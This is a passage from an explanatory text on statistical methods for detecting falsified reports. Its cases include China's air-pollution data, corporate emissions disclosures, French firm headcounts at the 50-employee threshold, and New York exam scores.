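Ghanem and Zhang obtained confidential daily concentrations of all three pollutants for 113 cities from 2001 to 2010. For PM10, they list 61 cities with suspicious jumps, 55 percent of those they could classify. The list includes some borderline cases, and 52 cities have jumps that are statistically significant at the 5 percent level under their main setting. Shenyang had the most extreme score (−12.5). Beijing, Tianjin and Chongqing also clearly failed the test, while Shanghai passed.

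Testing more than a hundred cities will produce five or six failures by chance. Jumps in the wrong direction provide another check, since no official had a reason to move days from below the line to above it. Ghanem and Zhang's results include 11 cities with such jumps and equally strong scores. The test therefore seems to fail honest cities somewhat more often than it should, but not nearly often enough to explain 52 failures. Ghanem and Zhang also tested for jumps at 100 and 200 micrograms, where officials had nothing to gain by misreporting, and found no convincing ones.

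The other two pollutants, sulphur dioxide and nitrogen dioxide, provide a further check because they rarely decided whether a day counted as blue. PM10 was the main pollutant on about 74 percent of the days that missed the standard, sulphur dioxide on 9 percent and nitrogen dioxide on 0.2 percent. Ghanem and Zhang report no evidence of manipulation for either gas in their introduction, but in their detailed results 19 cities fail the test for sulphur dioxide, or 26 with borderline cases. That is far fewer than for PM10 but more than chance would produce, so some cities may have had a reason to falsify sulphur dioxide readings too. Nitrogen dioxide had too few days above the threshold for a reliable test.

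PM10 was also the easiest figure to change without inventing readings, because a valid daily average needed only 12 hours of PM10 data, compared with 18 hours for the gases. If a city measures 180 micrograms per cubic metre for half the day and 130 for the other half, the average is 155 and the day misses the standard. If the city then falsely blames a faulty instrument and discards four of the hours at 180, the average of the remaining genuine readings is 150 and the day counts as blue.

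### Matched pairs of cities

A jump at the threshold doesn't show on which days a city was likely to cheat. To look for those days, Ghanem and Zhang compared pairs of cities in the same province that were each other's nearest neighbour, keeping 13 pairs. One pair was Shenyang, which had the strongest jump of all, and Fushun, which had none.

Within each pair of cities, they matched days with similar weather, even if the dates differed. For example, they matched days with visibility of 7 miles, light wind, no rain and a temperature between 60 and 80 degrees Fahrenheit. If both cities report honestly, and if weather and visibility account for the relevant differences in air quality, the index should have the same distribution in both sets of days. They checked this with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the two cities in the share of days at or below any index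 value. They also compared the averages, and made the tests stricter because they covered many kinds of weather.

Nine of the 13 pairs differed in at least some weather, mostly when visibility was high and the wind was low. Ghanem and Zhang have a plausible explanation. On a clear day, residents have no obvious reason to doubt a good figure, and the true reading is more likely to be so close to the threshold that a small understatement is enough to get under it. Low wind matters because the pollution stays in place, whereas strong wind would blow it away and remove the need to misreport.

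The pattern might simply reflect the amount of data. The average wind speed was only about 5 miles an hour, so calm days were much more common than windy ones, and a difference is easier to detect with more data. The method also depends on neighbouring cities differing only in how honestly they report. If one city has more construction dust near its monitors, its PM10 can be higher on days when both cities have the same visibility.

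The two methods mostly agree. In all nine pairs that differed, at least one city also failed the McCrary test, though in one pair the failure was marginal. But in three of the four pairs that did not differ, one city failed the test or came close. A difference between two cities also may not show which one is at fault.

### How many days were false?

The height of a jump doesn't tell us how many days changed sides. Ghanem, Shen and Zhang (2018), in *Turning a Blind Eye?*, estimated this for 111 cities. They assumed that cities only falsified days that were slightly over the line, and that the false figures were slightly under it. So for PM10 values between 135 and 180 micrograms, they used the number of reports but ignored the exact values. They fitted a flexible curve to the rest and used it to predict how many days were truly at or below 150. Then

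share of blue-sky days falsified = (reported blue-sky days − predicted blue-sky days) / reported blue-sky days

If a city reports 300 blue-sky days and the curve predicts 291, the estimate is nine false days, or 3 percent. The average estimate was 3.1 percent, or 8.5 days per city per year. Under the scoring formula, 8.5 days were worth a little under one point out of 20.

The published version, *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation* (Ghanem, Shen and Zhang, 2020), estimates that Beijing reported about 208 false blue-sky days over the decade. These made up between 4 and 16.8 percent of the blue-sky days the city reported each year. The other cities with ten years of data averaged an estimated 94 false days, and the highest had 396.

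These numbers are less certain than the jumps because, like the bunching estimates for taxes, they depend on a guess about a part of the distribution that nobody can observe. The method also counts every surplus blue-sky day as false. Officials told Ghanem and Zhang that some cities had temporarily shut factories to reach their targets. If a city did this on days when it expected a reading of 160, and the air really improved to 145, the method would count those days as false too.

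Ghanem and colleagues searched 48 characteristics of mayors and Communist Party secretaries for predictors of falsification, and found only one in their main analysis. Cities whose party secretary had a degree from an elite university had about 2.4 more suspect days a year. The reason is uncertain, but a badly fitting curve wouldn't obviously produce this difference, so the result points towards falsification by officials.

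### Digits and round numbers

Some tests for invented figures don't need a legal threshold at all. Benford's law says that in many collections of numbers, the first digit is d with probability

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

so about 30 percent of the numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5 percent with 9. The reason is easiest to see with steady growth. A company has to double its emissions to go from 1,000 tons to 2,000, but an 11 percent rise takes it from 9,000 to 10,000. It therefore spends much longer at figures that begin with 1. People who make up numbers tend not to reproduce this pattern.

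Myllymäki, Pham and Sihvonen (2026), in *Global variation in GHG emissions disclosure quality*, applied the law to about 23,000 annual reports of greenhouse-gas emissions by companies in 42 countries. For emissions from the companies' own operations, the first digits were:

| First digit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benford's law (percent) | 30.1 | 17.6 | 12.5 | 9.7 | 7.9 | 6.7 | 5.8 | 5.1 | 4.6 |
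| Reports (percent) | 29.7 | 18.2 | 12.5 | 9.7 | 8.2 | 6.8 | 5.7 | 5.1 | 4.2 |

The average gap between the data and Benford's law is only 0.2 percentage points, but Myllymäki and colleagues conclude that the data deviate substantially from the law. To compare country groups of different sizes, they repeatedly drew 300 reports at random from each group and found an average gap of 1.4 points. That gap is almost entirely sampling noise, because 300 numbers that follow Benford's law perfectly would show an average gap of about 1.36 points by chance.

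Myllymäki and colleagues also found that companies reported emissions totals just below round numbers, such as 10,000 or 1,000,000 tons, more often than totals just above them. No legal duty starts at a million tons, so some companies seem to care how the number looks. In countries with strong legal institutions and high concern about the climate, companies also reported unusually many tiny reductions from the previous year compared with tiny increases. The researchers acknowledge that some of these reductions may be genuine.

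The first-digit test did not detect the bunching below round numbers. A company that reports 9,950 tons instead of 10,020 changes the first digit from 1 to 9, yet nines were slightly rarer than Benford's law predicts. The law also requires data that range over several powers of ten, so one city's daily PM10 readings, or the emissions of plants gathered near a 100-ton limit, wouldn't follow it even if every figure were true.

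Honest rounding can produce a false positive in any of these tests. The weather observers who recorded visibilities of 10 or 15 kilometres had no reason to lie, but their readings produced far bigger jumps than the pollution index did. Legal thresholds are often round numbers too. If a duty applies above 100 tons and honest managers round 100.4 down to 100, their reports will cluster at 100, where the duty doesn't apply.

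Rounding should create similar piles at round numbers that have no legal meaning, so researchers can check for it there. The Chinese data show little sign of rounding. Ghanem and Zhang found no such jumps at 100 or 200 micrograms, and in Chen and colleagues' data more days had an index of 99 than of 100.

### Falsification that leaves no jump

A city that lowers every reading leaves no jump at the line, just like the plants that all understate their emissions by 5 percent. Ghanem and Zhang think cities are unlikely to have avoided a jump, because they had to report every day without knowing how the rest of the period would turn out. That would make selective lies hard to disguise, but it wouldn't stop a city from distorting its readings every day. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* describes concerns that local governments sprayed water near monitoring stations to get better readings. A city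 that did this all year could pass the McCrary test. Comparing readings before and after the monitors were automated, as Greenstone, He and colleagues did, is a better way to catch this.

Moving monitoring stations has a similar effect. In 2006 Beijing stopped counting readings from two stations in heavy traffic and added three stations away from traffic. The two traffic stations had recorded nitrogen-oxide levels twice as high as the others. Andrews concludes that this change may explain the whole 10.8 percent fall in nitrogen dioxide that the city reported between 1998 and 2006. Chen and colleagues call moving stations gaming, but whether it counts as misreporting is debatable, since each reading may be accurate.

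Even a very large jump can't show which reports are false. If Chengdu's air in 2007 was as likely to be just under the line as just over it, then about 26 of the city's 52 reports from 96 to 100 were true, and the false ones look exactly the same. An inspector who picked one of these reports and called it false would be wrong about half the time, unless she had a separate measurement of the air on that day.

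## Evidence from a second measurement of the same quantity

An independent measurement can show which reports just below a threshold are false, and whether some parties really stopped just short of it. Suppose the authority puts its own meters on the thousand invented plants that face the 100-ton limit. Of these plants, 70 report totals between 95 and 100 tons, and 30 report totals between 100 and 110. If the meters also show 70 and 30, the plants really emitted those amounts, whether they cut production or moved it elsewhere. If the meters show 40 and 60, either about 30 plants gave false figures or the meters and the reports measure different things.

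The threshold helps separate these two explanations. If the meters include emissions from starting up the furnace and the reports leave them out, the reports will be too low at every plant, including plants that emit 60 tons and have nothing to gain from underreporting. If managers lie because of the limit, the gap between metered and reported emissions should widen suddenly at 100 tons.

Random error in the second source is a harder problem. If the meters are typically off by 5 tons in either direction, a real cluster of plants at 99 tons will appear in the meter data as a low mound between about 89 and 109 tons, and accurate reports will look false. The absence of a cluster in the second source is therefore evidence against the reports only if that source is precise enough to show one.

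### The embassy monitor in Beijing

The US embassy in Beijing measures PM2.5 (particles up to 2.5 micrometres across), and American officials gain nothing from blue-sky days. *Statistical corruption in Beijing's air quality data has likely ended in 2012* (Stoerk, 2015) compares the embassy's hourly readings with the city's daily index from the end of 2007 to March 2013. The city reported many days at or just below 100 and very few just above it, until it added PM2.5 to the index on 31 December 2012. The embassy's readings had no such gap in any period. Stoerk concludes that driving bans and other emergency measures on borderline days didn't cause the gap, because cleaner air would have produced one at the embassy too.

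This argument is weaker than it looks because, until the end of 2012, the city's index used PM10 from many stations, while the embassy measured PM2.5 at one. On days with an index above 50, the correlation between the two was 0.71, so each explains only about half of the variation in the other. Even if driving bans had kept PM10 just under the limit, the embassy's readings on those days would have varied too widely to show a gap a few points wide. The earlier satellite and visibility checks could have missed such a gap for the same reason.

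Stoerk also tested the first digits of both series against Benford's law. He measured the misfit with

χ² = sum over the nine digits of (observed frequency − expected frequency)² / expected frequency

and calculated it for successive 60-day windows. The city's figures fitted badly until the end of 2012 and closely afterwards, while the embassy's fitted well throughout. So the improvement probably came from the city's measurements rather than from the air.

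But the fit could have improved without more honest reporting. On the day it improved, the city added PM2.5, ozone and carbon monoxide to its index, which would change the spread of the numbers even if every reading had always been true. Dialogue Earth's *Official air pollution data in Beijing still failing the public* adds that roadside stations, which the city had shut before the 2008 Olympics, had recently reopened. The official data Stoerk used stop eleven weeks after the change, so the evidence that manipulation ended comes from a single winter. He acknowledges that neither of his tests would detect a city that lowered all its readings.

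### Five cities from 2015 to 2017

In 2013 the central government stopped counting blue-sky days and began to judge cities by how much they cut their annual average particle concentration, so a reading of 101 no longer mattered more than any other. An official who wanted a lower average would gain most by understating the worst hours.

Turiel and Kaufmann (2021), in *Evidence of air quality data misreporting in China*, looked for this in hourly PM2.5 readings from January 2015 to June 2017. They studied five cities with a US embassy or consulate monitor. By then both governments measured PM2.5, so the comparison avoids the mismatch in Stoerk's data. For each city they averaged the eight to twelve government stations, giving the most weight to those nearest the US monitor, and estimated

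US reading = a + b × government reading + error

Across the five cities, a was 4.4 micrograms per cubic metre and b was 1.016, so the US monitors usually read a little higher. Turiel and Kaufmann don't treat this difference as misreporting, because the US monitors are in the urban core and the government stations are more spread out. They searched for single hours in which the usual relationship did not hold. Their procedure gives every hour its own correction term and keeps only the terms significant at the 1 percent level, so about one hour in a hundred should be kept by chance alone.

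| City | Unusual hours expected by chance | Unusual hours found | Share of these in which the government reading was too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing | 208 | 310 | 64 percent |
| Shenyang | 201 | 293 | 79 percent |
| Shanghai | 196 | 189 | 49 percent |
| Guangzhou | 203 | 273 | 68 percent |
| Chengdu | 204 | 325 | 73 percent |

Every city except Shanghai had too many unusual hours, and in most of those hours the government reading was too low. Low readings were more common when the air was very dirty. In the dirtiest of the unusual hours, government stations reported between 18 percent (Shanghai) and 41 percent (Guangzhou) less than the US monitors. These percentages are based on only 77 hours across all five cities, including just two in Shanghai.

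Turiel and Kaufmann tested the method in places where they thought they knew whether officials had tampered with the data. In Taiwan, where they assumed that officials were honest, five pairs of neighbouring stations had no significant excess of unusual hours. In the Chinese cities of Xinyu and Xinyang, the environment ministry had caught officials tampering with one station each in September and October 2017 by stuffing cotton yarn into the sensors and spraying them with mist. The method found a clear excess in both cities in those two months. It also found one in several earlier periods, so the tampering may have begun earlier or the method may sometimes raise false alarms.

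The link between suspicious hours and dirty air is partly built into the calculation. An hour is classed as suspicious when the US reading is much higher than expected from the government reading, so these hours tend to have high US readings even if nobody lies. Shanghai had the same link with pollution despite having no excess of suspicious hours.

The location of the monitors can also make the government figure look too low. A smoky fire near the consulate can raise its one reading a lot while barely changing the average of ten stations elsewhere. The check in Taiwan compared single stations with each other, so it couldn't reveal this problem. Shanghai is some evidence against this explanation, because one US monitor was compared with a government average there too. A real improvement can also look like misreporting. If a city closes a factory beside an official station on a bad day, the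 station will correctly record cleaner air, while a US monitor across town may record no change.

Stoerk's conclusion doesn't conflict with Turiel and Kaufmann's, because Stoerk looked for figures moved across the line at 100 in one city, while Turiel and Kaufmann looked for understated peaks after that line had lost its importance. They also cite Liang and colleagues, who found that government readings in the same five cities from 2013 to 2015 were no lower overall than the American ones. That finding is compatible with Turiel and Kaufmann's result too, because hours with unusually low government readings outnumber those with unusually high ones by only about 500 out of 101,245, and together they change the overall average by less than 0.2 micrograms.

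Such a small change would hardly have helped an official meet an annual target, so the supposed motive is doubtful unless many smaller understatements escaped the test. Still, some officials did tamper with data. After a series of scandals, China made it a crime in December 2016 to put filters on monitors or alter readings, according to Caixin's *Nation Criminalizes Tampering with Air Pollution Data* (2016). In 2017, the ministry caught officials in seven cities manipulating data.

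### French firms with 49 employees

French firms that reach 50 employees have to hold elections for a works council, which represents the staff, and share some of their profits with employees. In *Comment se comportent les entreprises à l'approche des seuils d'effectif ?*, Mikayelyan, Moura and Zbalah (2025) used tax returns for 2018 and counted 1,213 firms with 49 employees but only 537 with 50. Economists have often taken this spike as proof that firms refuse to grow.

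Employers also send the social-security system a record for each employee, with pay, hours and the dates of the job. Payroll software produces these records, and mistakes can bring heavy fines. Firm sizes calculated from the records have no spike at 49 employees.

The two sources could disagree because they define size differently. Employers report on the tax form their average headcount across the last days of the four quarters, while many social-security figures count full-time equivalents over the year. An employer who ended some contracts on 29 June and hired the same people back on 1 July would greatly reduce the first figure but barely change the second. The spike would then come from avoidance by employers who reported their size accurately.

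Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, used the job records to rebuild the quarter-end headcount that employers report on the tax form. The rebuilt count has no spike, unlike the reported one. This rules out the explanation that employers were timing contracts to change their quarter-end headcount, because that would have produced a spike in both counts.

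They then compared the two counts firm by firm for 2002 to 2015. Only 10 to 20 percent of firms reported exactly the rebuilt number. Even well below the threshold, where firms had no reason to lie, about half reported a lower one, so much of the disagreement is carelessness or confusion about whom to count. But around 50 employees, the share of firms that understated their count rose from about 50 to 70 percent. Firms with 50 employees were unusually likely to understate by exactly one, firms with 51 by two, and firms with 52 by three. The pattern weakens further up but is still visible more than 20 employees above the threshold.

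There is good evidence that the false numbers are in the tax returns rather than in the count rebuilt from social-security data. If an unusually large number of firms really had 49 employees and errors in the rebuilt count hid this, the rebuilt count would show some of those firms with 50 employees and others with 48. Firms with a rebuilt count of 48 would then be unusually likely to report one more employee in their tax returns. Askenazy and colleagues found no such peak.

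So nearly all of the spike is misreporting. The rise from 50 to 70 percent suggests that about a fifth of the firms just over the threshold underreported their size because of it. There may still be a small real effect. In the social-security data, Mikayelyan and colleagues found slightly more firms with 30 to 50 employees than they expected, and these firms grew a little more slowly. The excess depends on their assumption that, without the threshold, the number of firms would fall with size along a straight line on logarithmic scales. They found no sign that firms avoided the threshold by creating subsidiaries, replacing workers with machines or relying on interns and apprentices.

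Firms have a reason to lie on this form, even though the tax office doesn't check the number and the main duties legally depend on full-time equivalents. Many firms' tax figures are public, while employees and unions can't see the data they would need to calculate the legal figure. When the declared size reaches 50, the share of firms with a works council in the following year jumps from about 25 to 60 percent. There is almost no jump at 50 full-time equivalents. Part of this link may arise because firms that already have a council have less reason to hide their size.

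Even experts can find the legal figure hard to calculate. In one dispute over profit-sharing for 2005, the works council's auditor counted 50.31 workers for November 2004 and the employer's auditor counted 49.98. France's highest civil court settled the matter in 2017.

### The cost of the French rules

False headcounts matter for estimates of what the rules cost the economy. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen) inferred the cost from the distorted distribution of firm sizes. It put the loss below 1 percent of GDP if wages are flexible and above 5 percent if wages can't fall. *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022) cites a later estimate by Garicano's team of 3.4 percent, or 92 billion euros in 2019. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen,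 2021) estimated that the rules reduce innovation by about 5.4 percent.

These studies relied mainly on tax headcounts. If a firm with 53 workers reports 49, a model that uses the reported figure treats it as a firm that gave up four jobs. In the social-security data, firms that declared 49 employees grew about as much as firms that declared 50 or more. However, a firm with about 50 employees earned about 55,000 euros a year less if it declared at least 50. Askenazy and colleagues attribute about 40,000 euros of this to works councils and profit-sharing. The profit-sharing half goes to the workers, so it isn't a loss to the economy.

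Aghion and colleagues reply in an online appendix that the social-security data also have errors. Up to 18 percent of the hours are imputed and agency workers are missing, which could hide a real spike. This is a fair criticism of the full-time-equivalent count but a much weaker one of the rebuilt headcount, because the headcount needs no data on hours and the tax form also leaves out agency workers.

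Their second reply is better. They estimate the cost mostly by comparing firms well below and well above the threshold, so false reports near it matter less. They also describe a version of the Garicano model in which firms can cheat and risk a fine, and cheating changes only the estimated fixed cost of the rules, which is tiny. But Askenazy and colleagues found that cheating carries almost no risk of a fine, and that more than half of firms with around 70 full-time equivalents had filed no report of a works-council election. If many large firms ignore the rules, comparing large and small firms can't show what full compliance would cost. The spike is no longer good evidence of lost growth, and the total cost is very uncertain.

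The spike has also been shrinking. In 2016, 39 firms declared 50 or 51 employees for every 100 that declared 48 or 49, and by 2022 the figure was 52. Mikayelyan and colleagues suggest two reasons. Since 2020, most duties have applied only after a firm has been above the threshold for five years in a row, and since 2018, the social-security agency has sent firms an official count each year. The ratio began to rise in 2018, which fits the second reason better.

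### Satellites and company emissions

*Emissions dissonance* (Lepere, Maso and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison for greenhouse gases. It matches the 2022 emissions that 279 companies reported from their own operations with figures from Climate TRACE, a non-profit project that estimates emissions at individual sites. For 75 companies, the reported figure was at least 20 percent below the Climate TRACE figure. The typical gap in this group was 248 percent of the reported figure, so a company that reported 100 tons would have a Climate TRACE estimate of about 348 tons. Of the 75 companies, 33 were American energy companies, and 35 said that auditors had checked their sustainability reports.

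Lepere and colleagues call the Climate TRACE figures "observed" emissions, but the oil and gas figures come partly from engineering models of how wells and refineries work, and Climate TRACE publishes no numerical margins of error for them. If a company reports less than Climate TRACE estimates, the company's figure may be too low, Climate TRACE's may be too high, or both. The comparison also involves no emissions threshold at which a duty begins, so it can't show whether the gap between the two figures widens suddenly at one.

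Definitions can also create large gaps. Lepere and colleagues divide a site's emissions among companies according to their shares in it, but under a common accounting rule, a company reports all emissions from the sites it operates and none from sites that others operate. If it has a 40 percent share in an oil field that another company runs, its report can correctly leave out emissions that the study assigns to it. Incomplete data have the opposite effect, because Climate TRACE names the owners of sites in only 14 of about 80 subsectors, and a missing site makes a company's estimate too low.

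Direct measurements of methane also point to underestimates. The Environmental Defense Fund's satellite, MethaneSAT, collected data for just over a year from May 2024. Inside Climate News' *MethaneSAT Releases First Global Assessment of Oil and Gas Climate Pollution* reports that the results cover 45 regions with half of the world's onshore oil and gas production, and that emissions far exceeded the official inventories. Gizmodo's *Feds Are Downplaying Methane Leaks in America's Biggest Oil Field* puts the largest discrepancy in the Permian Basin of Texas and New Mexico, where the satellite measured 410 tons an hour, compared with 104 in the US government's inventory.

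MethaneSAT's team attributes such gaps partly to many small, scattered sources that the satellite could detect. That suggests incomplete estimates more than invented numbers, and a regional total can't show which company's report is wrong. The data can still help detect real changes. In one part of the Permian, producers in New Mexico, which has strict methane rules, released less than half as much methane relative to their output as producers across the border in Texas. Differences in the wells or pipelines could explain some of this, but false reporting couldn't, because the satellite doesn't use the companies' reports.

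Checking a single site requires an instrument with finer resolution and many measurements. The International Energy Agency's *Recent insights from methane emissions studies* describes GHGSat satellites that have traced 8.3 million tons of methane to over 3,000 individual coal, oil and gas sites. One study found methane coming from coal sites 47 percent of the time, but from oil and gas sites only about 15 percent of the time. Suppose an oil site releases 1,000 kilograms an hour for 15 percent of the year and nothing otherwise, and its operator truthfully reports an average of 150 kilograms an hour. Most satellite passes would find no methane, and the others would find almost seven times the reported average. An inspector with only one of those high readings might accuse an honest company of lying.

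## Evidence from changes in who measures and how

Researchers often have no second instrument, or only one too coarse to check a single site. They can sometimes manage without one when an authority changes how it collects the figures. Suppose the managers of the hypothetical plants have always copied the totals from their own meters onto a form, and from 1 July each meter sends its readings straight to the authority. One plant reported 1.8 tons a week in June, and its meter shows 2.1 in July, although it ran the same hours and burned the same fuel. The manager was probably leaving out 0.3 tons a week, a seventh of the true total.

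Such a jump includes all the false reporting that the new system stops, whether or not it happened near a threshold. But part of the jump may come from something else that changed on the same date. The jump will also understate the earlier false reporting if the manager now makes a real cut instead, and it will leave out any trick that still works, such as cooling the air around the sensor.

### China's automatic monitors

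In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020) applied this reasoning to Chinese air pollution. Previously, the central authority didn't validate a city's readings, so the city's environmental bureau could omit polluted hours or record lower numbers to meet its blue-sky-day target. The central government then connected the stations to a network that publishes their readings every hour and raises an alert when readings from neighbouring stations are inconsistent. The stations kept the same PM10 equipment and method, so a new instrument can't explain a change in their PM10 readings.

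The government set a deadline of 1 January 2013 for 74 heavily polluted cities and 1 January 2014 for another 116. A third group got newly built stations, which had no earlier data. Greenstone and colleagues had readings from before and after the switch for 654 stations in 123 cities.

They used a regression discontinuity in time, which fits one trend to the readings before a date and another to the readings after it, and measures the gap between the two trends on the date itself. In simplified form,

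reported PM10 = b × (1 after automation, 0 before) + trend + station + calendar month + weather + error

where the trend can differ before and after the switch, and b is the jump. The main estimate uses readings up to 263 days on each side and gives the nearest days the most weight. The adjustment for the calendar month matters a lot, because most cities switched on 1 January, in the dirtiest season of the year.

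Reported PM10 jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre after automation. Greenstone and colleagues call this a 35 percent increase, but they divide by the post-automation average of 99.5 micrograms. So the old reports left out about a third of the pollution. The rise was 41 percent of the average that the stations reported in 2012, which was 85 micrograms.

Greenstone and colleagues found no jump in monthly satellite measurements of particles after adjusting for season and weather, and the margin of error allows for a rise of only 6 or 7 percent. A real increase from 85 to 120 micrograms would have raised the old pollution index by about a quarter, which should have raised the satellite readings by about 10 percent, based on the relationship Chen and colleagues found between the two. The satellites should therefore have shown a real change, though not by a wide margin. The US embassy and consulate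 monitors showed no significant jump either.

The switch also brought stricter rules on missing data. A daily PM10 average now needed 20 hours of readings instead of 12, which made it harder to discard high readings. To see whether the rules alone could explain the result, Greenstone and colleagues looked only at stations with few missing readings in the year before the switch. They still found jumps of 27 to 56 micrograms, depending on how strictly they defined "few".

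Half of the cities in the first group and 14 percent of those in the second switched before their deadline. An official who had been underreporting pollution could have chosen a time of year when pollution was falling anyway, which would have hidden the jump. Greenstone and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with only the 84 cities that switched on the deadline, and found a larger jump of 57 micrograms. The early cities may have timed the switch to hide the jump, or cities that had underreported less may have been more willing to switch early.

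The higher figures also lasted longer than one smoggy winter would explain. Greenstone and colleagues matched stations in cities that made the switch on 1 January 2013 with the nearest stations in cities that waited until 2014. Over the following year, reported PM10 in the first group rose by roughly 27 to 38 percent relative to the second, although the estimate for the last six months is imprecise.

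### Differences between cities

Greenstone and colleagues could estimate a separate jump for each of the 74 cities whose readings had no long interruption before the switch. Reported PM10 rose by a statistically significant amount in 33 of them, whereas chance alone would produce about two such results. Twelve cities had jumps of more than 75 micrograms.

One station in Zhuzhou, in Hunan province, reported an average of about 11 micrograms with very little variation until automation. Its readings were then several times higher and varied with the seasons. Readings at a station in Beijing barely changed after automation, which fits Stoerk's conclusion that the capital's figures had improved by then.

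The average amount of underreporting is much less certain than its existence. The mean jump across the 74 cities is 29 micrograms, but it falls to 17 when more precise estimates are given more weight. For the second group of cities as a whole, it is 65. Greenstone and colleagues also trained a neural network on the readings after automation to predict PM10 from satellite data and weather, and applied it to the earlier period. By this method, the true average before automation was 24 micrograms higher than the reported one.

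Poorer cities and dirtier cities were more likely to have a significant jump. The result for dirtier cities is partly arithmetic, because omitting a third of a city's pollution creates a bigger jump when the city has more pollution. An index of corruption convictions among officials did little to predict which cities had a significant jump.

### False figures far from the threshold

The discontinuity tests on Chinese data could only detect days that cities moved across the blue-sky line. Ghanem, Shen and Zhang estimate about 8.5 such days per city per year. Even if the report for each of those days was 45 micrograms too low, the largest understatement their method allows, a city's annual average would fall by only about 1 microgram. Their data end in 2010, shortly before Greenstone and colleagues' data begin, but days like these can't account for most of a 35-microgram jump. Most of the underreporting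 must have happened elsewhere in the distribution, as it did in Zhuzhou, where the typical report was far from the limit of 150. A discontinuity at a threshold can therefore be good evidence of deliberate misreporting but a poor measure of its total size.

Other changes after automation support the view that the earlier figures were false. The bunching at 150 micrograms disappeared, and Greenstone and colleagues found none at six other category limits. PM10 readings also varied 42 percent more within a month, as one would expect if officials had been lowering the highest readings. Sulphur dioxide readings, which rarely decided a city's index, did not jump significantly. Nitrogen dioxide readings rarely decided it either, but they rose by 3 parts per billion, about 15 percent of their 2012 average, so some of the false reporting may have covered every pollutant.

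### New York's exam scores

A change of grader can expose false exam scores in the same way. *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, 2019) studies the Regents exams, which New York high-school students must pass to graduate. For most of the study period, teachers at the student's own school marked the papers. Scores run from 0 to 100, and the pass mark was 65, although older cohorts could get a lower diploma with 55. Schools had to mark maths and science papers a second time if the score was between 60 and 64, which gave teachers an opportunity to add the points a student needed to pass.

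Students can't aim for exactly 65, because only the graders see the chart that converts points into a final score. If graders scored honestly, the distribution of scores should therefore be smooth around the pass mark. Dee and colleagues found too few scores just below each mark and too many at or slightly above it. They estimated what the distribution would have been without manipulation by fitting a curve to the scores further away. By this estimate, between 2004 and 2010 teachers raised about 44 percent of the scores that would have fallen just short, or nearly 6 percent of all 1.6 million exams. In English, one more point for an essay typically added four points to the final score, so a 63 became a 67.

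In February 2011 two newspapers published analyses of the odd distribution. That May, the state told schools to stop marking exam papers a second time. New York City then had teachers from other schools mark the papers at central sites. It started with about half of its high schools in June 2012 and included all of them in 2013.

| June exams | Scores just below 65 that teachers raised, schools in the 2012 pilot | The same, other schools |
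|---|---|---|
| 2010, before the reforms | 73 percent | 62 percent |
| 2011, second marking banned | 17 percent | 13 percent |
| 2012, central grading in pilot schools only | 0.4 percent (not statistically different from zero) | 12 percent |
| 2013, central grading everywhere | None | None |

The 2012 comparison is the most convincing part. Both groups of schools sat the same exams under the same ban, and the remaining manipulation vanished only where other teachers marked the exams. The city didn't choose the pilot schools by lottery, but Dee and colleagues found no sign of systematic selection. They can't say whether central grading would have been enough without the ban, because no school tried that.

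These percentages cover only scores that teachers lifted over the mark, not points they may have added to every paper. The exam study is weaker in this respect than the Chinese one, which compares overall averages before and after the change.

Dee and colleagues think that teachers inflated scores mostly to spare their students the consequences of narrowly failing. The inflation was at least as common before the city and the federal government began to judge schools by their results. In an experiment that offered some schools bonuses tied partly to exam results, teachers in those schools inflated slightly fewer scores than teachers in the others. An auditor who looked for false reports only where the reporting party stood to gain would have missed this inflation.

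Once teachers stopped raising scores, most students who lost an undeserved pass retook the exam and earned one. Among students near the passing mark, the share who passed at the first attempt fell by 27 percentage points, but the share who passed within two years fell by only 11. Those who still did not pass lost a large benefit, since an inflated score raised a student's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points. But an inflated score also made students about 10 points less likely to complete the requirements for a more advanced diploma, probably because some moved on without learning the basics.

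### Tampering with the sensor

Automation protects readings between the sensor and the ministry, but people can still tamper with the air that enters the sensor. In October 2016, almost two years after the last cities had to join China's network, police arrested five environmental officials in Xi'an for stuffing cotton yarn into the pipes of air-quality monitors, according to Caixin's *Northern China Chokes on Fake Emissions Data* (2017).

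Factories did similar things. In early 2017 the environment ministry inspected 8,500 businesses in 18 badly polluted northern cities and found that more than 3,100 had altered the data from monitors the government required them to install. Caixin describes a glass company that hired an unlicensed equipment maker to change its nitrogen-oxide readings, and a porcelain maker whose altered monitor showed negative emissions of sulphur dioxide. The ministry didn't pick these cities at random, so the share of more than a third can't be applied to the whole country. But it is high enough to show that an automatic monitor is a weak safeguard when the regulated business has access to it.

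If Xi'an's officials had blocked the pipes both before and after monitoring was automated, the readings would have been too low throughout and no jump would have appeared. The estimates for Chinese cities are therefore closer to a minimum. But Greenstone and colleagues' conversations with regulators suggest that officials usually left out readings or changed them on paper, which automation prevents.

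### Cleaner air on the days that count

An official who can't alter a reading can still reduce pollution while someone is measuring it. Beijing did this openly for the 2008 Olympics, when it closed factories and restricted driving. Readings taken during such a clampdown are accurate, and people do breathe cleaner air, but the readings are a poor guide to air quality during the rest of the year.

In the United States, the schedule for measuring particle pollution made it possible to reduce pollution just for the days when it was measured. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) judges whether each county meets national limits on this pollution. A county that breaks the limits faces stricter rules for its factories and may lose federal money for roads. To save money, many monitoring sites operate only every sixth day, and for years the EPA published the dates in advance.

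Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare particle levels on monitored and unmonitored days at 1,193 sites monitored every sixth day. Levels were 1.6 percent lower on monitored days, and the five unmonitored days did not differ from each other. The comparison is unusually free of confounding, because a six-day cycle falls on every day of the week in turn and it's hard to think of anything else that repeats every six days.

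Zou also looked in places where nobody had a reason to respond to the schedule. He found no gap around sites that measured every day, or around monitors for toxic pollutants, which mostly followed the same six-day calendar but had no legal limit to enforce. At 490 sites that closed during the period, the gap was about 2 percent while the monitor was running and disappeared afterwards.

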